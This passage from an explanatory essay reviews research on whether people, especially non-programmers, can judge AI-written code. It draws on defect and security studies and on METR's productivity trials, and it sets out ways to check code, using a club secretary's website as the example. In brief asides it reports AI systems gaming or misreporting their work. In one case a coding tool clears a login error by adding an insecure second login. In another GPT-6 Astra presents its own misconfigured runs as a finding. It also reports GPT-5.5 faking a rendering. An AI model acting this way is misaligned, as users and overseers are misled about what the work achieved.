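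These experiments used different tasks and newer models, so they do not exactly replicate the 2022 study. Two older experiments also had mixed results. Mousavi and colleagues report that in Sandoval's experiment with 58 students, an AI assistant increased critical security bugs by less than 10%. They also report that in Asare's experiment with 25 people, Copilot made code more secure on the harder problem and had no significant effect on the easier one. Overconfidence about security is common with or without AI, but the evidence that AI increases it is weak.

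### Why skill mattered in one experiment and not in another

Self-rated skill went with better results on the silent defects. But in the experiment on assertions, neither programming experience, knowledge of Python, experience of writing assertions nor use of language models predicted accuracy. The security experiments disagree in a similar way:

| Experiment | What people did | How results varied with skill |
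|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Found and fixed silent defects | Fixed 17%, 39% and 57%, from beginners to advanced users |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Judged assertions | No detectable link |
| Perry and colleagues | Wrote short, security-related programs | People who had taken a security class wrote somewhat more secure code (p = 0.049) |
| Jost and colleagues | Built part of a web application | More secure code with more programming experience, but no benefit from security experience |
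| Mousavi and colleagues | Judged the security of their own code | Less experienced people were wrong more often, but this could be chance |

The link between skill and fixing silent defects could be partly due to chance. The six beginners faced two silent defects each, so their 16.7% success rate represents about 2 fixes out of 12. Two more fixes would have doubled that rate. The overall correlation between skill and success was 0.34, with a p-value of 0.041, so slightly different results could have made it non-significant.

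The researchers also counted repairs, which require skill at writing code. In four cases, people noticed a silent defect but failed to fix it. If all four involved beginners, then beginners noticed half of their defects, and most of their disadvantage was in repairing code. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that we can infer little about evaluation skill alone from these numbers.

The tasks may also have called for different abilities. To find a silent defect, people could read the requirements, think of a test case that would expose it and run the program, which programmers do all the time. The assertions required them to work out the logic of one dense line, which most programmers rarely do. Nine of the ten people who thought aloud reported no more than moderate experience with assertions, although seven were professional programmers, so years of ordinary programming may give people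 little practice at this.

Finally, the participants in the assertion experiment may have been too similar for differences in skill to show. Most had between one and ten years of experience and at least moderate skill in Python. An experiment that compared them with beginners might well have found a difference. Still, with 86 participants, the researchers were less likely to miss a very strong link within the range they studied.

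In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with 59 computer science students, coding agents hid differences in background skill. Students who used agents were productive at first but understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend. The first version of a program may therefore be poor evidence of whether its maker could judge it.

In the experiment on silent defects, less skilled users were roughly as confident as more skilled ones, which is a problem for anyone relying on a beginner's approval. As with the code models, though, this similarity is enough to make the least skilled the most overconfident. The advanced users were also too confident, since they failed to fix more than four in ten silent defects.

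### People who cannot read code

Everyone in the experiments on silent defects and assertions could read Python, so neither experiment tested people like the secretary. Extending the trend in the silent defects experiment to people who can't read code suggests that he would catch almost nothing. But someone could catch any of the six defects without reading code, because each would show up in the program's output if they tried the right case, such as two classes that run back to back or a member who attends two classes on the same day. A club secretary might think of these cases more readily than a programmer who has never run a club.

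No experiment seems to have given non-programmers a mix of sound and faulty AI-built applications and counted how many of each they accepted. Thorgeirsson's students in Zürich never saw the code, but they all knew some programming, and their scores combined how well they described an application with how well they judged it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which beginners accepted generated code without validating it. It also notes conflicting studies of people who program for their own purposes. One reported that checking data by eye worked, and another reported that it made people overconfident in incorrect results.

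The closest test, *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), gave 11 non-programmers a great deal of help in identifying the correct database program for each of 240 questions in English. One example is a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty program might list the first names of cat owners and of dog owners separately, then return the names that appear on both lists. This usually gives the right answer, and even an expert could easily overlook the fault.

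The non-programmers judged the candidate programs by their answers, without having to look at the code. A computer searched for a small set of data on which the programs gave different answers, and people chose the answer that looked right. In the pets example, the data could be a table in which Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat. The faulty program returns "Alice", which a non-programmer can see is wrong because neither Alice has both pets. Each person chose up to three times per question, and the system then combined everyone's choices to pick the most likely program.

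The selected programs were correct for 75% of the questions, the same accuracy as the database experts who had originally written programs for those questions. Codex's own first choices were correct for only 59%. So people who can't read code can judge it accurately, at least when they understand the question and see a small, revealing example.

This is good evidence that people can sometimes judge a program without the skill to write one. It doesn't show that non-programmers can do so unaided, because the computer did the hardest part by finding the revealing example. Zhong and colleagues also kept the examples small, with about ten records per question in their simulations, compared with an average of more than 33,000 in the original sample databases. The secretary has to think of his own Alice Jones and Alice Smith, and he can't see from his website that he needs them.

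## Why skilled people also misjudge what AI did for them

When the secretary tells the committee that he did well with the AI tool, he is judging his own results as well as the website. Programmers do the same when they say how much time a tool saved them. Experienced programmers were badly wrong about this in the best-known test, from early 2025, which suggests that lack of skill is not the only cause of such errors.

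### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial they ran at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The trial had four steps:

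1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it.
2. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer did the task, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and recorded the time spent.
4. After the last task, the developer estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

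On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models.

Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). Outside experts' predictions were further off, with 34 experts in economics predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 in machine learning predicting 38%.

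The 19% slowdown is based on times that the developers recorded themselves. For the tasks that also had screen recordings, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the developers' own times showed 24%. The developers' forecasts also correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. They seem to have known how long their tasks took, but not how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

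The recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the result away and doing it by hand. The slowdown seemed worse on tasks developers already knew well, but one developer thought AI had saved three hours on an unfamiliar task.

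### A reanalysis of the same tasks

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's public data and reproduced its estimate of an 18.8% slowdown. With only 16 developers, the confidence interval depends on the statistical method. A method suited to small samples gives −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero, so the slowdown is less certain than the original interval suggests. The developers' estimate that AI had saved them 20% of their time is far outside both intervals, so the evidence that they misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

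Lijo also found that the slowdown was 19% for a typical task but 24% for total working hours. The effect on individual tasks is even less certain, because each task was done only once, either with AI or without, and nobody can see how long it would have taken the other way. AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

### What has changed since

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved time.

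The trial probably missed the largest time savings, though. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from joining. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

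AI models have continued to improve. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Opus 4.6 made in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, but both models are much newer than those in the 2025 trial.

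The 19% slowdown therefore applies to experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew extremely well. It is no guide to how much AI speeds up programming now.

The finding that developers misjudged the effect is still evidence that self-reports can be badly wrong, but nobody has shown that they are wrong by the same amount today. When METR surveyed technical workers in 2026, it knew of no other study that had collected self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. Self-reports may have become more accurate, because large savings are easier to notice. A developer who finishes in 2 hours a task that used to take 20 can probably tell without a trial that AI helped.

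### What people report now

METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. This makes sense if people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Someone who builds a barely needed dashboard in an hour instead of days gains a lot of speed but not much value.

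METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial. If so, their estimates may have become more accurate, or they may have overcorrected. AI may also help less with the work they do.

METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Only two had public work it could examine, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. These two cases don't show that the typical answer is too high. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

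Other surveys give reasons to treat self-reports cautiously. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports on an Atlassian survey in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI tools were improving at the time, so the drop may have more to do with who answered, or what they counted as a saving, than with the tools. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, found that perceived effects on productivity were more positive than objective measurements.

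Developers' self-reports and their activity logs sometimes agree in direction. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of surveyed developers said AI had made them more productive. In the activity logs, the amount AI users typed rose by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. But developers who type more don't necessarily achieve more, so we can't tell from the logs whether they judged the size of the gain correctly.

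### Reasoning questions with ChatGPT

Outside programming, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared people's estimates of their scores on a test taken with AI to their actual scores. The 246 participants answered 20 reasoning questions in the style of the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each question.

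The AI users got 13.0 questions right on average, while a norm group that had answered the same questions without AI for Jansen and colleagues averaged 9.5. The AI users thought they had got 16.5 right, so they overestimated their score by about three and a half points, roughly as much as they outscored the norm group. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly better than the people working with it.

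Fernandes and colleagues then looked for the Dunning-Kruger effect with a statistical model. It represents a person's skill by a number *θ*, and the function Φ turns positions on a normal curve into proportions. The share of questions a person gets right is Φ(*θ*), and the share they believe they got right is:

Φ((*θ* + *b*) / *σ*)

Here *b* is a general tendency to overestimate oneself. If *σ* is 1, people's beliefs rise with skill as steeply as their scores do. If it is larger, beliefs rise less steeply, which produces the Dunning-Kruger pattern. The best estimates were *b* = 0.23 and *σ* = 1.78 for the norm group, and *b* = 0.45 and *σ* = 1.01 for the AI users. Putting these values into the formula gives:

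| Questions right out of 20 | Believed right, without AI | Believed right, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 13 | 12.7 | 15.9 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Without AI, the weaker people in the table overestimate themselves and the stronger ones underestimate themselves. With AI, they all overestimate themselves.

The unmodelled averages are less clear-cut, with the lowest-scoring group of AI users overestimating their score by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. As in the 1999 studies, such a difference can appear even if everyone judges their own performance equally well. ChatGPT also brought most people's scores close together, leaving little difference in skill and making any effect of it harder to detect. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they did, rather than removing a bias.

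These results don't show that AI made people overconfident. The second study by Fernandes and colleagues doesn't support the claim in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that AI widens the gap between performance and self-assessment. The study had 452 participants and offered money for accurate estimates. People with ChatGPT got 13.3 questions right and thought they had got 17.1, while people without it got 9.7 right and thought they had got 13.6. AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount, so both groups overestimated themselves by nearly four points.

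Knowing more about AI didn't help either. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. That accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Because participants rated their own knowledge, the result could mean that people who overrate themselves on one thing tend to do so on another. The result counts against the hope that technical knowledge of AI would fix the problem, but it is no reason to think that such knowledge makes anyone a worse judge.

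### Less effort and less time

The developers in 2025 may have misjudged how long their work took because work that feels easier also seems shorter. Some of them said that AI made the work less effort, and one "didn't really think about some of the problems" when using it. Others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they probably benefited from it in some way, and the benefit may have been that work felt more comfortable.

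People can also check their work less when a task feels easy. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) summarises research suggesting that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. This could help explain why ChatGPT users didn't notice their wrong answers, although people without ChatGPT overestimated themselves just as much.

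The evidence that people confuse ease with speed is weak. The developers in METR's trial recorded their times accurately, regardless of how the work felt. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers and found that 86% were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, though around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied even though they reported saving only half an hour. Many engineers can therefore like a tool without believing that it saves them much time.

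### No view of the alternative

A better explanation is that people never see how the same task would have gone without AI. The developers in the trial had some basis for comparison because they did nearly half of their tasks without it, but each did only about 15 tasks, which varied greatly in length.

A rough calculation shows that even a developer who kept perfect records could easily have been unsure whether AI was helping. According to Lijo, the standard error of the trial's estimate was 0.080 on a logarithmic scale. One developer's tasks are about a sixteenth of the total, so an estimate based on them alone would have a standard error about four times as large, or 0.32. If that developer measured a slowdown of 19%, the true effect would probably lie between a 36% saving and somewhat more than a doubling of the time.

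This explains why individual developers could be wrong, but not why they were wrong in the same direction on average. They probably relied on their expectations, since their estimate after the trial (20%) was close to their forecast before it (24%). This is consistent with several sham-AI experiments that Fernandes and colleagues cite, in which people overestimated the benefits of an AI system that did not exist.

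Better access to records doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators saw confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers remained uncertain about what it showed overall.

### Taking credit for the tool's work

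People may also mistake the tool's ability for their own. The best evidence comes from education. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Students with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice sessions. In a later test without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not recognise that their performance had declined when they took an exam without it.

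The law school questions don't fit this explanation well. Before the test, the 246 people in the first study thought they would get 11.6 questions right on average without AI, and that estimate barely changed afterward. They also thought ChatGPT alone would have got nearly 18 right, more than they thought they had got right using it. They seem to have overrated the tool rather than claimed its work as their own.

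They believed that AI had added 4.9 points to their score, but a rough comparison with the norm group suggests that it added about 3.5. The rest of the amount by which they overestimated their scores came from overrating what they could do unaided.

### Costs that other people pay

People can also overrate the time a tool saves because they don't see the extra work it creates for others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A programmer may correctly judge that a tool halved the time needed to finish a change, but not know that a colleague spent an extra hour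 reviewing it.

Some of the cost may come later, as undetected errors. Lijo discusses an experiment in which business consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% of them got the right answer. With GPT-4 and some instruction in using it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60.0% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes each, but made 24.5 more errors per hundred attempts. Dividing the time saved by the extra errors gives the point at which the saving disappears:

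11.5 / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes per error

AI therefore saved time overall on this problem only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. A consultant would notice the time saved immediately but might never learn about the error.

### Whether competence cures the gap

The developers in METR's trial were about as competent as anyone could be at their tasks, yet they still misjudged what AI did for them. Their skill helped them tell long tasks from short ones, and skilled programmers may catch more faults in AI-written code, but neither ability lets them know how the work would have gone without the tool. Experienced developers were already overconfident in their estimates of working time long before AI coding tools existed.

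This doesn't refute Kruger and Dunning's dual burden, which allows for skilled people misjudging themselves too. The trial also had no beginners, so it can't show whether they would have misjudged the effect even more. But it does make satisfaction weaker evidence of incompetence. If experts can be pleased with a tool that may have slowed them down, the secretary's satisfaction with his tool is poor evidence that his inability to program has misled him.

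The secretary may even be a better judge than an expert of how much time the tool saved. He knows that without it the club would have had no website or would have paid someone to build one, and he can be fairly sure that it saved him weeks of learning to program. An expert who claims to work 20% faster would need to know how long the same work would have taken without the tool, and experts don't usually find that out in ordinary work. But the secretary would have saved just as much time if the website exposed every member's address, so the time saved isn't evidence that the site is secure.

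## Ways to judge code without being able to write it

The secretary knows the tool saved him time, but he needs a way to check whether his website is secure without reading its code. Experienced developers sometimes need one too. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers with at least three years' experience work with AI agents. Nine, all doing familiar kinds of work, carefully reviewed every change. Three working outside their field let the agent write the code and didn't necessarily read it. They watched its decisions and the program's output, and two refused software packages the agent tried to install.

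Those two knew enough to be suspicious of an unexpected package, but the secretary probably wouldn't be. Some ways of judging code without reading it depend much more than others on the user being suspicious.

### Examples written before the code

The cheapest substitute is a list of examples that the user writes before the tool starts work. The secretary's list could include these:

| Situation | Action | Expected result |
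|---|---|---|
| A member's fee ran out in December | She pays on 3 January | The site lists her as paid for the new year |
| Nobody is logged in | Someone types in the web address of the membership list | The site refuses |
| Two people have the payment list open | Each ticks a different member and saves | Both ticks remain |

The tool can turn each row into an automatic test and rerun it after every change. It is important to write the rows before the code, because the expected results then come from the club's rules. If the tool writes the tests afterwards, it may take the expected results from what the program already does, and a faulty program will pass.

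Writing the list takes knowledge of the club but no programming, and the list can reveal only the faults that its rows cover. A club secretary will easily think of the January payment, but will probably think of the other two rows only if he has heard of such problems before.

The secretary could ask the tool to suggest examples, but then he has to judge them. In the experiment by Kaufman and Murali, even programmers rejected only about half of the incorrect assertions. One of these was about a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, each once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is 1, but the assertion gave 1, 1. The mistake is much easier to see in the example than in the code, so the secretary should ask for examples with actual names and amounts.

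Someone who cannot write code may find it harder to tell whether the examples cover enough. The programmers rated how completely each assertion described its function, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with a measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect.

### Automatic scanners

A scanner is a program that checks other programs for known kinds of faults. Some scanners search the source code for patterns, such as a password written into it. Others send test requests to a running website or compare the packages a program uses with public lists of vulnerabilities. Quality scanners look for code that is hard to follow or duplicated.

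A security scanner comes with its own list of requirements, so the user only has to run it. This helps because over half of the vulnerabilities in the audit of vibe-coded applications violated a requirement that the user had never stated. A scanner can check whether a site scrambles its passwords, for example, because nearly every site should.

Scanners do much worse with rules that differ from one site to the next. A chess league may want to publish its list of members, while the sports club doesn't. A scanner may report that a database has no access rules, but if the rules let every member read every address, it can't determine whether the club wanted that.

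The secretary also has to act on the scan's results, which might include sixty warnings, and he can't tell which matter. If he asks the tool to clear them, it may remove a warning without fixing its cause, much as the tool in one audited application got rid of a login error by adding a second, insecure way to log in. If the scan produces no warnings, he may take that as proof that the site has no faults.

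### Choosing a programmer to ask

A competent programmer could probably find all three of the website's silent defects, but the secretary would have to choose the programmer. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, begins with the passage in the *Charmides* about the doctor and the impostor. He asks whether novices can have good reasons to trust one expert over another while they remain novices. Suppose one programmer tells the secretary that his site is fine and another tells him to take it offline tonight. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help him choose:

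1. the arguments that each expert gives, including their replies to each other
2. agreement from other experts
3. other experts' assessments of the two, including credentials such as degrees and accreditation
4. signs of interests or biases
5. track records

Many of the programmers' arguments will be "esoteric", Goldman's word for statements whose truth a novice can't assess. The secretary may still notice that one programmer answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because practised debaters can give those without knowing more.

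Agreement from a third programmer may add nothing at all. Goldman shows this with a likelihood ratio, the chance that an expert would approve the site if it is sound, divided by the chance that they would approve it if it is not. Suppose a programmer approves 90% of sound sites and 30% of faulty ones. The ratio is 3, so this programmer's approval raises an even chance that the site is sound to 75%. When another programmer approves it as well, the combined ratio is:

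(0.9 / 0.3) × P(second approves | first approved, site sound) / P(second approves | first approved, site faulty)

If the second programmer works independently and is equally good, the combined ratio is 9 and the chance rises to 90%. If the second always agrees with the first, the added fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 75%. The chance also stays at 75% if the second agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for sound and faulty sites. The secretary should therefore not tell one programmer what the other concluded.

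Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them are vouching for the holder. Credentials help the secretary only if they cover the right subject. A degree in computer science shows that someone can program, but perhaps not that they know much about website security.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A programmer who wants to rebuild the club's website has a reason to call the current one hopeless. The secretary could pay a fixed fee for the review and give the repairs to somebody else.

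Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence novices have for judging experts. Novices can find out which of an expert's past answers were right when a statement that only experts could judge at first later becomes easy to check. Few people can calculate the date of a distant solar eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Similarly, anyone can see whether an air conditioner works after the repair. Once novices have identified a few experts in this way, they can also give some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend.

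Someone who can't write code can often check a fault that a reviewer finds. If a programmer tells the secretary to log out and type in a certain address, and the names of all the members appear, the secretary has confirmed the fault himself in a minute. A report that nothing is wrong is harder to check. A site with an exposed membership list can run for years without a complaint, so a programmer with many satisfied customers may have been lucky.

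The main objection to Goldman's list is that using it also takes judgement. The secretary has to recognise an answer to an objection, and he may mistake a confident change of subject for one. He also has to decide whether two programmers are really independent or picked up the same bad habit from the same course. If these decisions require expertise in programming, the list does not solve the problem Socrates raised.

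Goldman partly agrees, admitting that novices seldom know experts' track records and often have weak grounds for treating them as independent, and he calls his own conclusion mixed. The objection seems right that the secretary can't prove from such evidence that a programmer deserves his trust. But he only needs to do better than picking a name at random, and confirming a fault by following someone's instructions takes very little judgement.

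### A second AI model as reviewer

The secretary could also have another AI model review the site, which would cost much less than hiring a programmer. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measures how many real bugs such reviewers catch. It takes bugs from open-source projects, traces each one to the change that introduced it, and gives an AI reviewer that change along with the rest of the project's code. Across 584 such changes, the strongest reviewers detected only about a third of the known bugs, and Google's commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, detected 8.1%.

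These were probably difficult cases. The projects had presumably accepted the changes, so any human reviewers had missed the defects too. The results therefore don't show that AI reviewers are worse than human ones.

If each reviewer independently catches a third of the faults, two will catch 56% and three will catch 70%. If they all miss the same faults, adding reviewers doesn't help, just as a follower's agreement adds nothing in Goldman's calculation. Copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case.

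Reviewers also catch some kinds of fault more often than others. *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, found that AI reviewers caught severe defects more often than minor ones, and did best with those that affect speed or reliability. Some defects were hard to find because reviewers needed knowledge from outside the change to recognise them. The secretary should therefore give the reviewer the whole site and the club's rules about who may see what.

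He should also ask it to look specifically for security holes. In the audit of vibe-coded applications, AI auditors found many vulnerabilities that researchers then confirmed by hand. We can't tell from the audit how many vulnerabilities the AI auditors missed, but the results suggest that an AI security review of a site like his would be well worth the small effort.

False alarms may be less of a problem than one would expect. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed proposed bug fixes, some correct and some plausible but wrong. Of their 232 rejections, 27 were of correct fixes, but in 24 of those the reviewer had described a real defect, usually one that the project's official fix also had. One of the other three rejections described a defect that doesn't occur, and the researchers couldn't verify the remaining two. A programmer might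 decide that one of the real defects doesn't matter for the task. The secretary would find that harder to judge, and each unnecessary repair risks breaking something else.

Haiku, the smallest of the three models, reported missing functionality once, compared with 9 times for Opus and 10 for Sonnet. These numbers are small, but the open membership list is a fault of this kind, because its access check is missing.

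Approval from an AI reviewer deserves less trust than a specific complaint. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Two of the AI tools found only 3.9% and 3.2% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. In one case, a human reviewer pointed out that a file referred to a folder that didn't exist, but the AI reviewer praised the file for its correct folder structure. The percentages may not apply to program code, and the paper doesn't estimate how often such praise occurs.

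Goldman's kinds of evidence are also useful for choosing an AI reviewer. A benchmark score is rather like a credential, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on it too heavily. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that rank highest on its own index of benchmark results. The tasks weren't code reviews, so models may do better or worse at reviewing code.

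A model might also rate its own output above better work by someone else, which would be the sort of bias Goldman warns about. This is a reason not to use the model that built the website to judge whether a programmer's version is better.

An earlier round of Epoch's tests shows why the person grading needs to know the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch's staff recognised the mistake, but a novice might have found the report convincing. By contrast, staff could check the results of one basic chart-making task by looking at the charts. Because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, Epoch dropped that task from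 the tests and now partly automates it.

An AI reviewer also needs access to the thing it is reviewing. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test in which AI agents did freelance projects while a second agent criticised their work like a demanding client. The agents completed 16% of the projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the model. The secretary's reviewer should likewise be able to log in as each of two members and try to open the other's pages, because a summary of the site won't show whether members can see each other's pages.

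### Tools that prompt the user to check

The makers of coding tools could also design them so that users check more. A tool could show uncertainty, for example by marking the features that the model rates as most likely to be wrong. This takes little effort from the user, but it works only if the marked features are the faulty ones. When Kaddour and colleagues had models estimate whether finished code was correct, the estimates barely separated successes from failures. A list of what nobody has tested would probably be more useful to the secretary, and agents can often supply this information when asked.

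A tool could also make users predict a result before it appears. Suppose the secretary asks for the total of 400 fees of £30. If he first has to type in what he expects, he will work out £12,000, and an answer of £11,370 will stand out. This only works if he can find the answer another way, and he may start typing anything just to get past the question.

In 36 of the 71 cases in the experiment on silent defects, people never produced a result that would have exposed the defect. In another five, they produced one but didn't realise what it meant, and predicting the result might have helped. In the 36, people first needed a better input, although having to predict the result might have led some of them to try one.

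A better design would therefore choose the input as well. Zhong's system for database questions did this by searching for inputs on which the candidate programs gave different outputs. A coding tool could build a feature twice and look for cases where the two versions behave differently. But if both versions leave the membership list open, this comparison won't reveal the problem to the user.

These designs at least give the user something to do. Explanations alone didn't improve programmers' judgement of assertions, and the alertness that follows a visible failure may wear off quickly.

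### Making undetected faults cheap

The secretary can also limit the damage from faults that nobody finds. If *p* is the chance that a fault causes harm and *s* is the severity of that harm, the expected harm from all the faults is the sum of *p* × *s*. If a reviewer finds a third of the faults and the tool repairs them all, this sum falls by about a third, provided those faults are as harmful on average as the rest. If the secretary leaves members' home addresses off the site, the faults that remain cannot leak them.

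Other limits are nearly as simple:

- A separate payment service can handle card numbers, so that the site never stores them.
- The AI tool can work on a copy of the site with invented members, without access to the real data.
- Daily backups allow the club to restore a list that the site has damaged.
- The treasurer can treat the bank statements and cash receipts as the record of who has paid, and the website as a copy of it.

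To set these limits, the secretary has to know what would hurt the club and its members, which he can judge better than most programmers. But he can get the limits wrong without noticing. The tool may still have access to the real data, and a backup that nobody has restored may be empty. He can test the backup by restoring it to a copy of the site. Limits also make the site less useful. If it doesn't store addresses, members can't use it to correct theirs.

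### The club website again

The table gives rough judgements of what each substitute would do for the invented website. The effort estimates are guesses, and a real site could easily differ.

| Substitute | Open membership list | Lost payment tick | Membership rule in four places | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples written first | Found, if he thinks of a visitor who isn't logged in | Found, if he thinks of two people saving | Missed changes found, if he has an example for each place | An evening |
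| Scanner | Perhaps found, if the site has no access rules at all | Probably missed | Perhaps found as repeated code | Minutes to run, longer to interpret |
| Programmer | Very likely found | Probably found | Probably found | A few hours' pay |
| Second AI model | Probably found, if it can try out the site | Perhaps found | Probably found, if it sees all the code | Under an hour |
| Predicting results | Missed, unless someone tries the address | Missed, unless two people save at once | Missed until the rule changes | Seconds each time |
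| Limits on data | Not found, but strangers see no home addresses | Bank statements or receipts reveal the mistake | Wrong reminders still go out | An hour or two |

The repeated rule is the hardest of the three to settle, because it causes no wrong result until the rule changes. Reviewers may also disagree about whether it needs fixing. *CR-Bench-v2* notes that even experts judge design and maintainability differently.

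It would make sense for the secretary to start with the limits and the examples, then have a second model look for security holes. If he still wants to keep home addresses on the site, he should pay a programmer to check who can read them. That is a small, clearly defined job and costs much less than a full review.

He still needs to know what to ask for, but that takes much less knowledge than building the site. He can ask what happens when two people save at once without knowing that a version number can prevent lost updates. He can also ask who could see or change something they shouldn't, and which rules the code repeats. These questions suit most websites, and a programmer or an AI model can suggest more. Even a vague request can help. When researchers repeated requests that had led to vulnerabilities, asking for production-ready code helped. Kruger and Dunning's students also became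 much better at marking their own card puzzles after ten minutes of training. It's uncertain whether a page of questions would help a club secretary as much, since websites can go wrong in many more ways than card puzzles.

Some requirements can come only from the secretary. If a member has asked the club to keep her new address from her former husband, who is also a member, even a site that shows the list only to members is unsafe for her. A code reviewer won't know that unless the secretary tells them.
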